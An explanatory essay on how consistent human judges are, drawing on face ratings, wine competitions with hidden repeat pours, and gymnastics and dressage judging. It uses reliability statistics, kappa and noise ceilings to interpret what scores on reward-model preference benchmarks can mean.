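# How consistent human judgments of beauty and quality are, and what this means for reward model benchmarks

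## How consistency is measured, and how reward models are scored

Judgments of beauty and quality vary between people, and one person's judgments vary from one occasion to the next. Researchers have measured both kinds of variation for wine, gymnastics, music, faces and pictures. Companies that build image and video generators now rely on the same sort of judgment. They pay people to choose the better of two outputs, and they train reward models, which score outputs, to predict those choices. A benchmark for reward models is a collection of such choices, with the human choice counted as the right answer. If other people, or the same people on another day, would have chosen differently, the best score a model can be expected to reach is below 100%.

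Suppose Ana and Ben each look at two generated images of a lighthouse. Ana prefers the left image and Ben prefers the right. A week later, Ana sees the same two images and chooses the right one. Comparing Ana's two choices gives information about test-retest reliability, which is how closely a judge's second judgment of an item matches their first. Comparing Ana's first choice with Ben's gives information about inter-judge agreement, which is how closely different judges' judgments of the same item match. Inter-judge agreement is easier to measure because judges don't have to return for a second session.

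Ana and Ben may disagree because one of them made an error. Ana may have been tired, missed a sixth finger, or found the images so close that she chose almost at random. They may also disagree because their tastes differ. Ana likes muted colors and Ben likes drama, and each would make the same choice every week. Ana's reversal suggests error in her case, but one reversal is weak evidence. Only repeated judgments by the same people can separate the two causes.

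In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* (Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie, 2018), sixty students rated 200 photographs of faces and then, without warning, rated them all again. Ten students were assigned to each trait. When they rated how masculine or feminine unfamiliar faces looked, a student's two sets of ratings correlated at 0.87 on average, and different students' ratings at 0.79, so nearly everything stable in those ratings was common to the group. For dominance, the figures were 0.62 and 0.37. Students agreed with their own earlier dominance ratings much more than with each other's, so treating all their disagreement as noise would discard real differences between them. The stable part of a preference that people have in common is called shared taste, and the stable part that is particular to one person is called private taste.

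### True scores, errors and the square-root bound

Test theory, the branch of statistics that psychologists developed for exams and questionnaires, starts from one equation:

observed score = true score + error, or X = T + E

The true score is the average that a measurement would approach if one could repeat it endlessly without memory or fatigue affecting the results. The Personality Project, a website on personality research, illustrates this with students who toss a coin before they state their age, adding a year for heads and subtracting one for tails. Each answer is off by one year, but the mean of each student's answers moves toward their real age with more tosses.

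If the errors are unrelated to the true scores, the variances add up: var(X) = var(T) + var(E). The reliability coefficient is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between items:

reliability = var(T) / var(X)

Reliability runs from 0, where the scores are all error, to 1, where they contain none. Lewis (2018), in *An Introduction to Classical Test Theory and Reliability*, equivalently defines it as the squared correlation between observed and true scores. Nobody can observe a true score, so researchers can't calculate reliability directly from this definition. But Lewis also shows that reliability equals the correlation between two parallel measurements, which they can calculate. Measurements are parallel if they have the same true scores and equally large errors.

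The coin-tossing students also show why a reliability figure from one population may not hold in another. The coin adds an error variance of 1. In a class whose real ages have a standard deviation of one year, the true variance is also 1, so the reliability is 0.5. In a town where ages have a standard deviation of 20 years, the same question and the same coin give a reliability of 400/401, or nearly 1. Lane, in *Measurement*, makes the general point that reliability is a property of a test in a given population, not of the test itself. When judges rate pictures, the population is the set of pictures. The same judges, judging in the same way, will look reliable on a set that mixes good and bad work and unreliable on a set of nearly equal quality.

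Now suppose that a model predicts the true score of every picture perfectly. Its predictions still won't correlate perfectly with what the judges wrote down. The covariance of T with X is just var(T), because the error is unrelated to T. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

correlation(T, X) = var(T) / (SD(T) × SD(X)) = SD(T) / SD(X) = √reliability

In Lane's example, where the reliability is 0.81, the highest possible correlation is 0.90. With a reliability of 0.30, it is 0.55. A second judge would correlate with the first at only 0.81 or 0.30, because the second judge's scores also contain errors. A model can therefore match a judge better than another judge does, and this needs no special explanation. Lane calls a correlation above the limit, which is the square root of the reliability, a red flag. He cites a 2009 review by Vul and colleagues, who found many published correlations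 between brain scans and personality measures that were higher than the reliabilities allowed. On closer examination, those studies had serious flaws in their analysis.

### What averaging does

More judges make for a more reliable score, because errors partly cancel in a mean. If r is the reliability of one judge, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of k judges:

reliability of the mean = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

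If the correlation between two judges is r = 0.30, the reliability of the average score is 0.90 / 1.60 = 0.56 with three judges and 3.00 / 3.70 = 0.81 with ten. A perfect predictor's correlation with the scores would rise from 0.55 with one judge to 0.75 with three and 0.90 with ten.

Lewis notes that the formula holds only for measurements that are parallel or differ by a constant. Judges who share a bias break this condition. If every annotator has learned from the same guidelines to reward sharp focus, averaging their scores does not remove that bias, and the calculation counts it as true quality.

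The effect of averaging also depends on whose judgments are averaged. Averaging many judgments by Ana removes her errors but keeps all of her taste, including the private part. Averaging one judgment each from many people also removes their private tastes, leaving what the group shares. Private taste then has the same effect in the formula as error, although no one has made a mistake.

An average rating can be highly reliable even when individual judges barely agree. Kramer and colleagues, following earlier work by Hönekopp, point out that an average correlation of 0.10 between judges gives the mean of 80 judges' ratings a reliability of 0.90. They also asked students how much each face resembled the student's own mother or father, so different students had no reason to agree. Their ratings of unfamiliar faces correlated at 0.08, yet Cronbach's alpha, a common statistic for the reliability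 of an average, was 0.48 with ten raters. Studies of faces usually report alpha, and readers who mistake it for agreement between individuals will greatly overestimate that agreement.

The intraclass correlation avoids some of this confusion, as long as the reader knows which version is being reported. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen, 2019) describes it as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. Its single-score form estimates the reliability of one judgment, not of the mean. This form has a consistency version, which ignores how strict each judge is overall, and an absolute-agreement version, which counts differences in strictness as unwanted variance. If one judge rates five pictures 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and another rates them 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, consistency is perfect at 1.00, but absolute agreement is 0.56. Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting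 both when judges differ in this way. The problem doesn't arise when judges choose between two images, because a strict judge and a lenient one can still pick the same image every time.

### Percent agreement and kappa

For choices and categories the simplest statistic is percent agreement, the share of items on which two judges give the same answer. Its weakness is that two judges who pay no attention to the items will also agree quite often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With p for the observed agreement and pₑ for the agreement that chance alone would give,

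kappa = (p − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is calculated from how often each judge gives each answer. If two judges each say "yes" 20% of the time and "no" otherwise, pₑ is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. Kappa is 1 when the judges agree perfectly, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Pairs of judges with the same percent agreement can have very different kappas. In each row of the table below, two judges answer "Does this image have a visible flaw?" for 100 images and agree on 80. The second and third rows use counts that Bland made up to illustrate this in *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*.

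| Both yes | Both no | Only first yes | Only second yes | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 80% | 50% | 0.60 |
| 10 | 70 | 10 | 10 | 80% | 68% | 0.375 |
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80% | 80% | 0.00 |
| 0 | 80 | 10 | 10 | 80% | 82% | −0.11 |

In the third row, the second judge answers "no" to everything, perhaps without looking. This judge has the same percent agreement as the one in the row above, but a different kappa.

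*From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a paper on the automatic analysis of court rulings, reports a real case close to the last row. Ratings of the form of legal summaries matched exactly in 78.6% of cases and never differed by more than one point, but kappa was −0.11 because nearly all the ratings fell into one category. *Systematic Literature Reviews in Software Engineering* (2020) describes a milder case, in which reviewers deciding which studies to include had 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.375. It attributes the low kappa to there being many more "no" than "yes" decisions.

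*Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) describes a dispute among statisticians over whether this is a fault in kappa. Gwet objects that pₑ is calculated as if judges made every rating at random, so it is a poor estimate of how much agreement came from chance. Kraemer and colleagues reply that reliable measurement is very hard when the items hardly differ. Bland's algebra partly supports both sides. If two judges are each right about 90% of items, whatever the true answer, they agree on 82% of items. Their kappa is 0.64 if half the items are truly "yes", but 0.25 if only one in twenty is. The judges are equally skilled in both cases, which supports Gwet's objection. But in the second case most of their "yes" answers are wrong, and anyone using those answers would want to know that.

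This dispute matters less for preference pairs. A preference pair consists of two outputs for the same prompt and a label for the one that people preferred. Researchers can shuffle which output goes on the left, so each judge should choose "left" about half the time. Chance agreement is then 50%, and kappa is 2p − 1, where p is the observed agreement rate, so 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.60 and 70% gives 0.40. The formula no longer holds if judges can also answer "tie".

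Two variants of kappa are common in work on images. Weighted kappa, for ordered scales, gives partial credit for near misses. Fleiss' kappa handles more than two judges and, in its usual form, treats all mismatches as equal. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) reports several statistics for one set of labels, in which four annotators graded 168 images. Pairs of annotators gave the same grade 57.6% of the time on average, and weighted kappa averaged 0.531. Fleiss' kappa was 0.350. Because the two kappas can differ this much on the same labels, comparing one study's weighted kappa with another's Fleiss' kappa is close to meaningless.

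### How a reward model learns and how a benchmark scores it

A reward model takes a prompt and an output and returns a number, which is meant to be higher for outputs that people like more. Developers use it to compare generators without hiring people each time. They also use it to train generators. The reward model scores a generator's outputs, and training shifts the generator toward outputs with higher scores. Errors in the reward model therefore pass into the systems trained with it.

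The usual way to learn scores from preference pairs rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If outputs A and B have scores s(A) and s(B), the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that a person prefers A:

P(A over B) = exp(s(A)) / (exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training starts with a network whose scores are poor and adjusts it, pair by pair, so that the formula gives higher probability to the choices people made. The penalty for each pair is −ln P, where P is the probability of the actual choice. If A leads by 1, the penalty is 0.31 when the label is A and 1.31 when the label is B. A label for B moves the two scores closer together.

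When 100 people judge one pair and 70 prefer A, the total penalty is smallest when A's score is ln(70/30), or about 0.85, higher than B's. This gap is the same whether all 100 people wavered, each with a 70% chance of choosing A, or 70 firmly prefer A and 30 firmly prefer B. Because each output has one score for everybody, error and personal taste both narrow the gap, and the trained model contains no record of which one did.

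*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) distinguishes reward models with an added component that outputs a score from general vision-language models that developers prompt to say which of two responses is better. A benchmark can grade both kinds by pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs on which the model picks the output labeled as better. Random guessing scores 50% on average. Pairwise accuracy doesn't depend on the gap between scores, so a reward model gets the same credit whether it scores the preferred output slightly higher or much higher.

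Multimodal RewardBench shows how such labels are made. It has 5,211 pairs of text responses to prompts that include an image. For open-ended tasks, three annotators compared each pair and could call it a tie. Yasunaga and colleagues discarded pairs if all three answers differed or the majority chose a tie, and labeled the rest with the majority's choice. This is a mild form of consensus filtering, which means keeping only the pairs on which annotators largely agreed. Yasunaga and colleagues also rewrote the instructions after pilot rounds, telling annotators to concentrate on major errors and omissions. The share of comparisons without disagreement rose from 63% to 75%, presumably in part because annotators paid closer attention and in part because the question was narrower.

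In early 2025, the best model tested picked the preferred response in 69.0% of the 654 general preference pairs. On short visual questions with known answers, the best accuracy was 87.2%. Sampling error doesn't explain the difference, since the standard error of the first figure is only about 1.8 points. The preference task may be harder for models. Its labels may also be less consistent, since the majority vote of three annotators can change with three new ones. The accuracy figures alone are not enough to determine how much each contributes.

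### The noise ceiling

A noise ceiling is the highest expected score that any predictor could reach on a benchmark, given the inconsistency of its labels. *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, a methods paper from neuroscience, describes it as the performance that the true model, the one that generated the data, would achieve. If a model's score is not significantly below the ceiling, the data cannot rule out that it is the true model, and only more data could reveal any remaining errors.

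If 70 of every 100 people would choose the left image in a pair, and a benchmark takes its label from one person picked at random, the best possible predictor answers "left" and is right 70% of the time. Two people picked at random agree on this pair only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Agreement between humans is therefore not the ceiling, just as a second judge's correlation fell short of the square-root bound, although papers sometimes treat it as one. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* presents its annotators' agreement under the heading of a human ceiling, but reports that an automatic judge matched the annotators' majority label with a weighted kappa of 0.729, higher than the kappa between any two annotators. A ceiling can still be calculated from agreement. *TripScore* (2025), on travel planning, converts 71.7% agreement between annotators with three possible answers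 into a ceiling of 83.9%, by assuming that errors fall evenly on the wrong answers.

Researchers who have every participant's answers can instead calculate upper and lower bounds for the ceiling. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) does this for judgments of how alike faces look. For the upper bound, it averages the rankings of everyone who saw the same faces and checks how well the average predicts each person's rankings. This overestimates the ceiling because the average includes that person's own answers. For the lower bound, it leaves each person out of the average used to predict their rankings.

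Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, did the whole calculation for a model that predicts how safe a street looks. In 70 sessions, participants gave 3,669 ratings to 494 street photographs on a five-point scale, and two people rating the same photograph differed by 1.17 points on average. The researchers repeatedly split each photograph's raters into two random halves, whose mean ratings correlated at 0.356. The Spearman-Brown formula converts this to a reliability of 0.525 for all the raters together. Parkinson and colleagues note that the square root of the reliability, 0.725 (the paper prints 0.737), limits agreement with that population of raters, not with people in general.

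Their model's predictions correlated with the mean ratings at 0.262, a little over a third of the ceiling of about 0.72 set by rater inconsistency. A second version did 44% better on the benchmark used to develop it, but its correlation with the ratings was 0.250. Parkinson and colleagues suggest that two such different systems would score about the same if something outside them limited both. Rater inconsistency cannot be that limit, because both scores are far below the ceiling it sets. The paper's other explanation fits better. Both systems had learned from only 49 photographs, taken in another country with a different camera setup.

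## Wine competitions that serve the same wine more than once

A wine competition can test its judges by serving them the same wine in several unlabeled glasses among the other entries, without telling them which glasses match. Any difference between the scores one judge gives that wine must come from the judge or from the setting, such as the wine tasted just before. A judge tasting thirty similar wines is also much less likely to recognize a repeat and give the same score from memory than someone shown the same face or picture twice.

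### Three pours from one bottle

The best-known test of this kind took place at the California State Fair's commercial wine competition. *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) analyzed the results from 2005 to 2008. Between 65 and 70 expert judges took part each year, in panels of four. Each panel tasted a series of 30 wines that included three samples from the same bottle. Each judge's score corresponded to no award, Bronze, Silver or Gold.

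About 10% of the judges kept their scores for a repeated wine within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes scored the same wine anywhere from Bronze to Gold. The remaining 80% or so fell in between.

A judge who ignored the wine and handed out the four results at random, each equally often, would give three glasses the same result 6% of the time, and would give them both a Bronze and a Gold 28% of the time. With several repeated wines, this judge would do even worse on both measures. Hodgson's judges were therefore better than random, though perhaps not by much at giving all three glasses the same result. The comparison is rough, because real judges don't use the four results equally often.

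Hodgson also ran an analysis of variance for every panel, to separate the variation in scores into differences between wines, differences between judges, and a remainder. Only about half of the panels gave awards that depended solely on the wine. In the rest, something else had a detectable effect, such as one judge being stricter than the others. A panel of four gives little data, so the analysis could easily have missed small effects in the panels where only the wine seemed to matter.

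These results reached a wide audience in June 2013, when the Observer, a British newspaper, argued that trained professionals "are terrible at judging wine". Decanter's *Are wine critics consistent?* (2013) describes the argument that followed. Tim Atkin, a wine writer who co-chairs a large competition in London, was among those who objected. He wrote in *In search of wine expertise* that Hodgson had only found some judges to be more consistent than others, and he asked how expert the judges who did badly were.

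In *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges*, Hodgson and Cao (2013) designed a test that judges pass by giving similar awards to identical wines, and calculated how often someone would pass by luck. That chance depends heavily on what counts as similar. If a judge chooses randomly from the four award groups for two pours of the same wine, the awards match 25% of the time but fall within one step of each other 62.5% of the time. A test that accepts awards one step apart therefore needs many repeats to make passing by luck unlikely. Few judges at a major competition passed, and many of those who failed had extensive experience in the wine industry.

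A judge who fails such a test may still be more consistent than chance. In *The Distribution of Ratings Assigned to Blind Replicates*, Bodington (2017) examined four tastings with hidden repeats and found that judges rated glasses of the same wine more similarly than would be likely by chance. About a third of judges came within one rank of perfect consistency, and two thirds within two ranks. These results are enough to reject the Observer's stronger reading. Bodington adds that the result depends on how the tasting is run, the judges' ability, and how much the repeated wine differs from the others.

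### Similar wines make judges look unreliable

The last of these conditions matters for every later comparison in this field because the same amount of error gives a lower reliability coefficient when the items are more alike, as in the example of the coin-tossing students.

Suppose a judge scores wines out of 100 with errors that have a standard deviation of 3 points for every wine. Two scores for the same wine will then typically differ by a few points, whichever flight it is in. The table shows how the reliability coefficient changes as the wines in a flight become more alike. The last column gives the chance that the judge would rank two wines from that flight in the same order at a second tasting, assuming that quality and errors are both normally distributed.

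| Standard deviation of true quality | Standard deviation of error | Reliability coefficient | Same order on a second tasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 3 points | 0.80 | 80% |
| 3 points | 3 points | 0.50 | 67% |
| 2 points | 3 points | 0.31 | 60% |
| 1 point | 3 points | 0.10 | 53% |

The judge's palate is the same in every row. A critic who saw only the last row would call this judge a fraud, and a critic who saw only the first would be fairly impressed. If the error stays constant, one can convert a reliability from one flight to another:

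new reliability = 1 − (1 − old reliability) × (old variance of scores / new variance of scores)

The variance of the scores falls from 45 in the first row to 13 in the third, so the conversion gives 1 − 0.20 × 45/13 = 0.31. In practice this is only approximate. Bodington (2023), in *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings*, cites several studies in which the spread of a judge's ratings changed from wine to wine, and in which some judges' ratings of the same wine varied more than others'.

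The wines in a competition flight are likely to be close in quality, because producers have little reason to pay to enter a wine they think is bad. Pairs of images from two good generators, or from one generator with the same prompt, are also likely to be close in quality, so low agreement on them doesn't prove that the annotators were careless.

Medals make judges look even less consistent, because a small difference in score can change the medal. The International Organisation of Vine and Wine, an intergovernmental body that sets standards for competitions, awards Bronze from 80 points, Silver from 85 and Gold from 90. If the judge from the table scored three pours of a wine whose true score is 87.5, the middle of the Silver band, all three would land in the same band only about 23% of the time. About 19% of the time, they would include both a Bronze and a Gold. Yet this judge has a reliability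 of 0.80 in a mixed flight, so a judge can fail a test based on medals and still rank wines reasonably well.

Hodgson also found that judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked. The width of the bands may explain part of this. On the scale above, every score from 0 to 79 means no award, while Bronze and Silver each cover only five points. If the same judge tastes a wine whose true score is 70 three times, it will almost always receive no award, even though the scores vary as much as before. Real faults must also play a part, since judges can easily reject a spoiled wine each time they taste it. Separating the two explanations would require comparing the raw scores instead of the medals.

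A judge can also look consistent just by giving every wine nearly the same score. Gawel and Godden (2008) checked for this in *Evaluation of the consistency of wine quality assessments from expert wine tasters*. Over 15 years, they collected scores from 571 people on an advanced tasting course in Australia, three quarters of them winemakers. The tasters knew they were being assessed, but not which wines in the large flights were duplicates. They scored overall quality out of 20 and could weigh its aspects as they liked.

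Gawel and Godden checked separately whether a taster's two sets of scores correlated and how far apart they were. The correlation was statistically significant for about two thirds of the tasters with red wines and about half with whites. Most tasters gave duplicates similar scores and put them in the same quality category moderately to very often. The majority did this while giving clearly different scores to different wines, so they weren't simply scoring every wine near the middle of the scale.

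These results suggest that tasters are much more consistent than Hodgson found. But the studies used different scales and different definitions of success, and a significant correlation is easier to achieve than three scores in one medal group. Scores were also more consistent for red wines than for white. Gawel and Godden suggest that tasters may have used the color of red wines as a cue to quality, since deep color tends to go with flavor. Color is easy to see and looks the same in both glasses, so relying on it could make scores more repeatable without making the tasting any better. The same could happen if annotators always preferred the brighter of two images.

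### What changes between identical glasses

A judge who unknowingly tastes the same wine three times doesn't have quite the same experience each time. By the last glass, the wine may have warmed up and been exposed to air for longer, and the judge has tasted other wines in between. Hodgson's test therefore measures the combined effects of the judge and the setting. Bodington's 2023 review covers the research on the setting, much of which is less firmly established than wine writers suggest.

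Serving order is the best-documented influence on scores. Many competitions have judges taste and score each wine without going back to it. In experiments in the 1950s, Filipello found that wines served early had an advantage under such rules. Mantonakis and colleagues found in 2009 that tasters who knew a lot about wine were more prone than others to favor the first and last wines in a series. Expertise evidently doesn't protect against this error and may make it worse. Other claims about order rest on anecdotes. Judges have told Bodington that it is tempting to overrate a sharp, dry wine after several sweet, alcoholic ones because it is refreshing. Some judges may also rate later wines relative to their score for the first.

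Fatigue is another of these less certain influences. Bodington lists a tired palate, rest breaks and meals as possible causes of order effects, and the University of California, Davis, warns prospective judges about them. But a decline in scores late in the day could come from tiredness, from the preceding wines or from the weaker wines being served last. Only a competition that served identical wines in random positions could separate these causes. Atkin maintains that the best tasters can judge 100 or more wines in a day with insight, but he gives no repeat scores to support this.

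Judges also favor particular numbers. In more than 8,400 ratings on the scale with thresholds at 80, 85 and 90, Bodington and a colleague found clusters of scores just below the thresholds. In another competition, scores clustered at nearly every multiple of five. These habits can make repeat scores match more often than the judge's impressions do. They also mean that a judge may see a larger difference between 89 and 90 than between 87 and 88, although averages and correlations treat the two differences as equal.

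Expectations affect ratings even when judges don't see the bottle. In 2014 Robert Ashton reported that judges rated New Jersey wines higher when he told them the wines were Californian, and Californian wines lower when he told them the wines were from New Jersey. At the California State Fair, the judges' forms list each wine's grape variety, vintage, alcohol and residual sugar. Bodington questions whether this still counts as blind tasting. Listing them is a particular problem for hidden repeats, because judges could more easily match up three glasses with the same details and then appear more consistent than they are.

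### Good judges and bad judges

An average across wine judges hides large differences between them. In *Rate the Raters*, Bodington (2021) examined the ratings that 54 judges gave to 2,811 wines in a commercial competition. For each judge, he calculated a multiple correlation, which measures how well a weighted combination of other judges' ratings predicts that judge's own. The correlation was strong and positive for most judges, but about 10% gave ratings that were indistinguishable from random ones.

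A multiple correlation isn't enough reason to dismiss that 10%, because it doesn't distinguish a careless judge from one with a stable taste that nobody else on the panel shares, such as a liking for lean, acidic wines. Distinguishing the two requires serving judges the same wine more than once.

Judges who score one repeated wine consistently may not be as reliable on other wines. *Evaluating the value of replicate tastings of a given wine* describes an experiment with randomly chosen members of the American Association of Wine Economists. They tasted three unidentified pours of one South African Sauvignon Blanc and three of one Pinotage, a red wine, along with five other wines of each variety, each poured once. Tasters who scored the three matching Sauvignon Blanc pours reliably mostly scored the other Sauvignon Blancs reliably too, but there was hardly any such link for Pinotage. A competition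 that screened its judges with a single repeated red might therefore dismiss some who score other wines reliably.

Judges differ in strictness as well as consistency. To find out why strictness varies, researchers from Spain and France analyzed 18,224 scores that 91 judges gave to 5,395 wines at the 2022 International Wine and Spirits Competition. They examined gender, credentials, occupation and the influence of fellow judges. According to *Women Judge Wine More Stringently*, a blog post about their work, they compared scores given to the same wine, so that differences between wines would not distort the results, and found that women gave lower scores.

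Each wine received about 3.4 scores on average, from a pool of 91 judges, so a wine that happened to go to strict judges had a worse chance of a medal than an equally good wine that went to lenient ones. Strictness would not have harmed the ranking if every judge had tasted every wine.

Physicians' diagnoses, fingerprint identification and criminal sentencing show unevenness similar to that of wine judging, according to *Noise*, a book by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein that Bodington's review cites. In those fields, too, the amount of uncertainty varies with the case and with the person judging it.

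### What panels recover, and what they don't

Competitions rarely rely on one judge. *Wine stars and bars*, an article on how to combine critics' opinions, notes that the California State Fair adds up the scores of three to five judges. The Judgment of Paris, a famous 1976 tasting of French and Californian wines, added up those of nine. Atkin says that the best competitions use teams to even out inconsistencies and personal preferences, and that at his own competition a wine may be tasted up to seven times at different stages.

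The Spearman-Brown formula shows how much this should help. In data from the 2019 California State Fair, Bodington found that correlations between pairs of judges mostly lay between 0.3 and 0.7. The table gives the reliability of a panel's total score for three correlations in this range.

| Correlation between two judges | Four judges | Nine judges |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
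| 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

On these figures, even a panel of four mediocre judges recovers much of what their assessments have in common. Gawel and Godden's data partly support this. Combining three tasters' scores made the results more consistent for red wines, but the improvement for whites was less clear.

Results from different competitions suggest that panels are less reliable than this. In *An Analysis of the Concordance Among 13 U.S. Wine Competitions*, Hodgson (2009) collected results for more than 4,000 wines, of which 2,440 had entered more than three competitions. Of those 2,440, 47% won at least one Gold, but 84% of these Gold winners also received no award in at least one other competition. From the number of Golds each wine won, Hodgson concluded that winning Gold at one competition was statistically independent of winning Gold at another.

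The 84% is the share of Gold winners that got nothing in at least one other competition, not the chance that a Gold winner would get nothing in the next one. A wine with a 46% chance of getting nothing at each of three other competitions would get nothing at least once 84% of the time, and a wine with more entries would need an even smaller chance at each. The 47% is also less impressive than it seems, because if every competition gave Gold to a random 15% of its entries, 48% of wines entered in four competitions would win at least one. A producer who enters often enough will probably win a Gold medal.

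Independence between competitions is the more damaging result, and it is hard to reconcile with the table. Suppose that panels at two competitions agree with a correlation of 0.63, the lowest figure for four judges, and that each gives Gold to its top 15% of wines. If the scores are normally distributed, a wine that won Gold at the first competition would have nearly a 50% chance of winning Gold again at the second. If the results were independent, its chance would be 15%.

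Part of the explanation is probably that judges on one panel taste under the same conditions. They may drink from the same bottle, in the same order, with the same details on their forms. If a sweet wine makes the next one seem sharp to all four judges, their agreement inflates the figures in the table. A different competition, with a different order and a different bottle, won't reproduce that agreement. Selection probably contributes as well. If producers send mainly their better wines to several competitions, those wines will differ little in quality, and correlations between competitions will be low for the reasons given above. Hodgson's result also concerns only Golds, so panels might agree about which wines are poor while disagreeing about which of the good ones are best.

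Competitions may also have different standards. De Nicolò and Dubois (2025), in *Quality Certification under Uncertainty*, separate this "competition risk" from "rating risk", which comes from which judges a wine happens to get and how the competition combines their scores. To reduce rating risk, they propose normalizing each judge's scores, so that a strict judge's 85 can count for as much as a lenient judge's 90. This helps if wines are assigned to judges at random. If one judge received much better wines than another, normalizing would wrongly remove part of the difference in quality.

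Atkin points out that the best producers regularly come out on top at his competition. If so, its results can't be due to luck alone, and repeated tasting may well be the reason, but he gives no figures to compare with Hodgson's. Hodgson and Cao conclude that wine competitions don't provide reliable recommendations. This seems right for a single Gold medal at the American competitions that Hodgson studied. But most judges' ratings can be partly predicted from their colleagues' ratings, so it doesn't follow that the judges have no tasting skill.

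De Nicolò and Dubois also propose sorting wines into groups whose scores differ by more than chance would explain. Two wines in the same group would get the same certificate, even if one scored slightly higher. For preference pairs, this would mean recording a tie whenever the votes were too close to show which output people prefer. A benchmark that names a winner for every such pair is like a competition that gives one wine Gold at 90 points and another Silver at 89.

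## Judging panels in sport, music and conference review

Hidden repeats like those at wine competitions are rare elsewhere. A gymnast performs a routine once, and each judge gives it one mark. The marks show how closely the judges agree and, combined with facts about the judges, can also reveal bias, such as higher marks for compatriots. They can't show test-retest reliability, so they can't separate the error in the judges' disagreements from private taste. If one judge gives a routine 8.1 and the others give it 8.5, the marks don't show whether that judge looked away at the wrong moment or would give 8.1 every time.

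### Measuring a judge against the panel

An execution judge in gymnastics starts from 10 points and deducts for faults such as bent legs and falls, following the rulebook, the Code of Points. Other judges score difficulty. *Judging the Judges* (Mercier and Heiniger, 2018) analyzed execution marks from 21 international competitions between 2013 and 2016. The data include 78,696 marks for 11,940 performances in artistic gymnastics.

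To calculate a judge's error, one needs to know the correct mark. The International Gymnastics Federation had reviewed some routines on video, but the reviews were too few and their methods too varied to supply correct marks. Mercier and Heiniger used the median of the panel's marks instead. If seven judges give 8.3, 8.4, 8.4, 8.5, 8.6, 8.6 and 9.0, the median is 8.5 and the error of the judge who gave 9.0 is +0.5. Mercier and Heiniger then grouped performances by their median mark and calculated the standard deviation of the errors in each group.

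The median includes the judge's own mark, which makes errors look about 4% too small on a panel of seven, if errors are independent and normally distributed. Mistakes that most of the panel share are a bigger problem. If five of seven judges miss a bent knee, the method counts the two who saw it as wrong. Mercier and Heiniger accept that this can happen on single routines, and rely on the median only over hundreds of performances.

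The errors shrink as performances improve. The first two columns below give fitted values for men's artistic gymnastics, from a companion paper on national bias. The last column shows how often one judge would correctly order two routines whose true marks differ by 0.1, assuming normally distributed errors and ignoring rounding.

| Median mark | Standard deviation of error | Correct order for two routines 0.1 apart |
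|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 0.31 | 59% |
| 8.0 | 0.24 | 62% |
| 9.0 | 0.15 | 68% |
| 9.5 | 0.09 | 78% |

Judges probably agree more closely on better routines because those routines have fewer faults to miss. If every fault carries the same deduction and a judge notices each one independently with the same probability, the variance of the marks is proportional to the number of faults, so it should fall linearly as marks rise. In artistic gymnastics it does fall almost linearly, although it doesn't reach zero for the best routines. The upper limit of the scale can't explain the pattern, because a median of 9.5 is more than five standard deviations below 10.

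Some apparatuses are harder to judge than others. In *Judging the judges*, a 2023 interview with Olympics.com, Mercier said that an error of 0.3 or 0.4 is completely normal for a pommel horse routine worth 7.5, whereas giving a vault 9.5 instead of 9.1 is "an outrageous difference". This is partly because the vault is the better performance, but pommel horse errors were still larger after Mercier and Heiniger allowed for performance level. Differences in judges' skill probably don't explain this, since judges move from one apparatus to another. Vaulters are no easier to rank, despite the more accurate marks, because many of them perform the same vaults about equally well. As with similar wines, even small errors can be large compared with the differences between them.

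To compare judges fairly, Mercier and Heiniger divide each error by the standard deviation usual for that apparatus and level of performance. A mark that is 0.3 too high counts as about 1 when the median mark is 7.0 and as 3.3 when it is 9.5. A judge's overall score is the root mean square of these values, which is 0 for a perfect judge and about 1 for an average one.

The federation had also graded judges by whether they ranked gymnasts in the right order. Mercier and Heiniger tested this by simulating 1,000 average judges marking the eight finalists in the men's floor exercise at the 2016 Olympics. The simplest ranking score counts the pairs of gymnasts that a judge puts in the wrong order, which is pairwise accuracy in another form. It penalizes a judge equally for reversing two gymnasts 0.1 apart and two a full point apart. Weighting each reversal by the gap made the ranking score largely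 duplicate the score based on marks. The federation stopped using rankings to grade judges. Benchmarks built from preference pairs also penalize small and large reversals equally, and they usually lack the marks needed to weight them.

### Eight sports, and the exception of dressage

In another paper, *Judging the Judges*, Heiniger and Mercier (2018) applied the method to artistic swimming, diving, dressage, figure skating, freestyle skiing, freestyle snowboard, gymnastics and ski jumping. In every sport except dressage, judges disagreed most about mediocre performances and less as performances approached perfection. In diving, trampoline and snowboarding, they also agreed about the worst performances, since everyone gives a very low mark to a snowboarder who falls.

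In dressage, riders guide horses through set movements, and judges mark how well the horses perform them. Heiniger and Mercier found that judges agreed most about average performances and disagreed more as the performances got better. This was true at every level of competition and for every judging position around the arena, so one poor vantage point can't be the cause. Their simplest explanation is that the judges have different ideas of what an above-average performance is. This seems plausible, since the sport's federation compares it to ballet. But each judge marked each ride only once, so we don't know whether a judge would give the same ride the same mark a second time.

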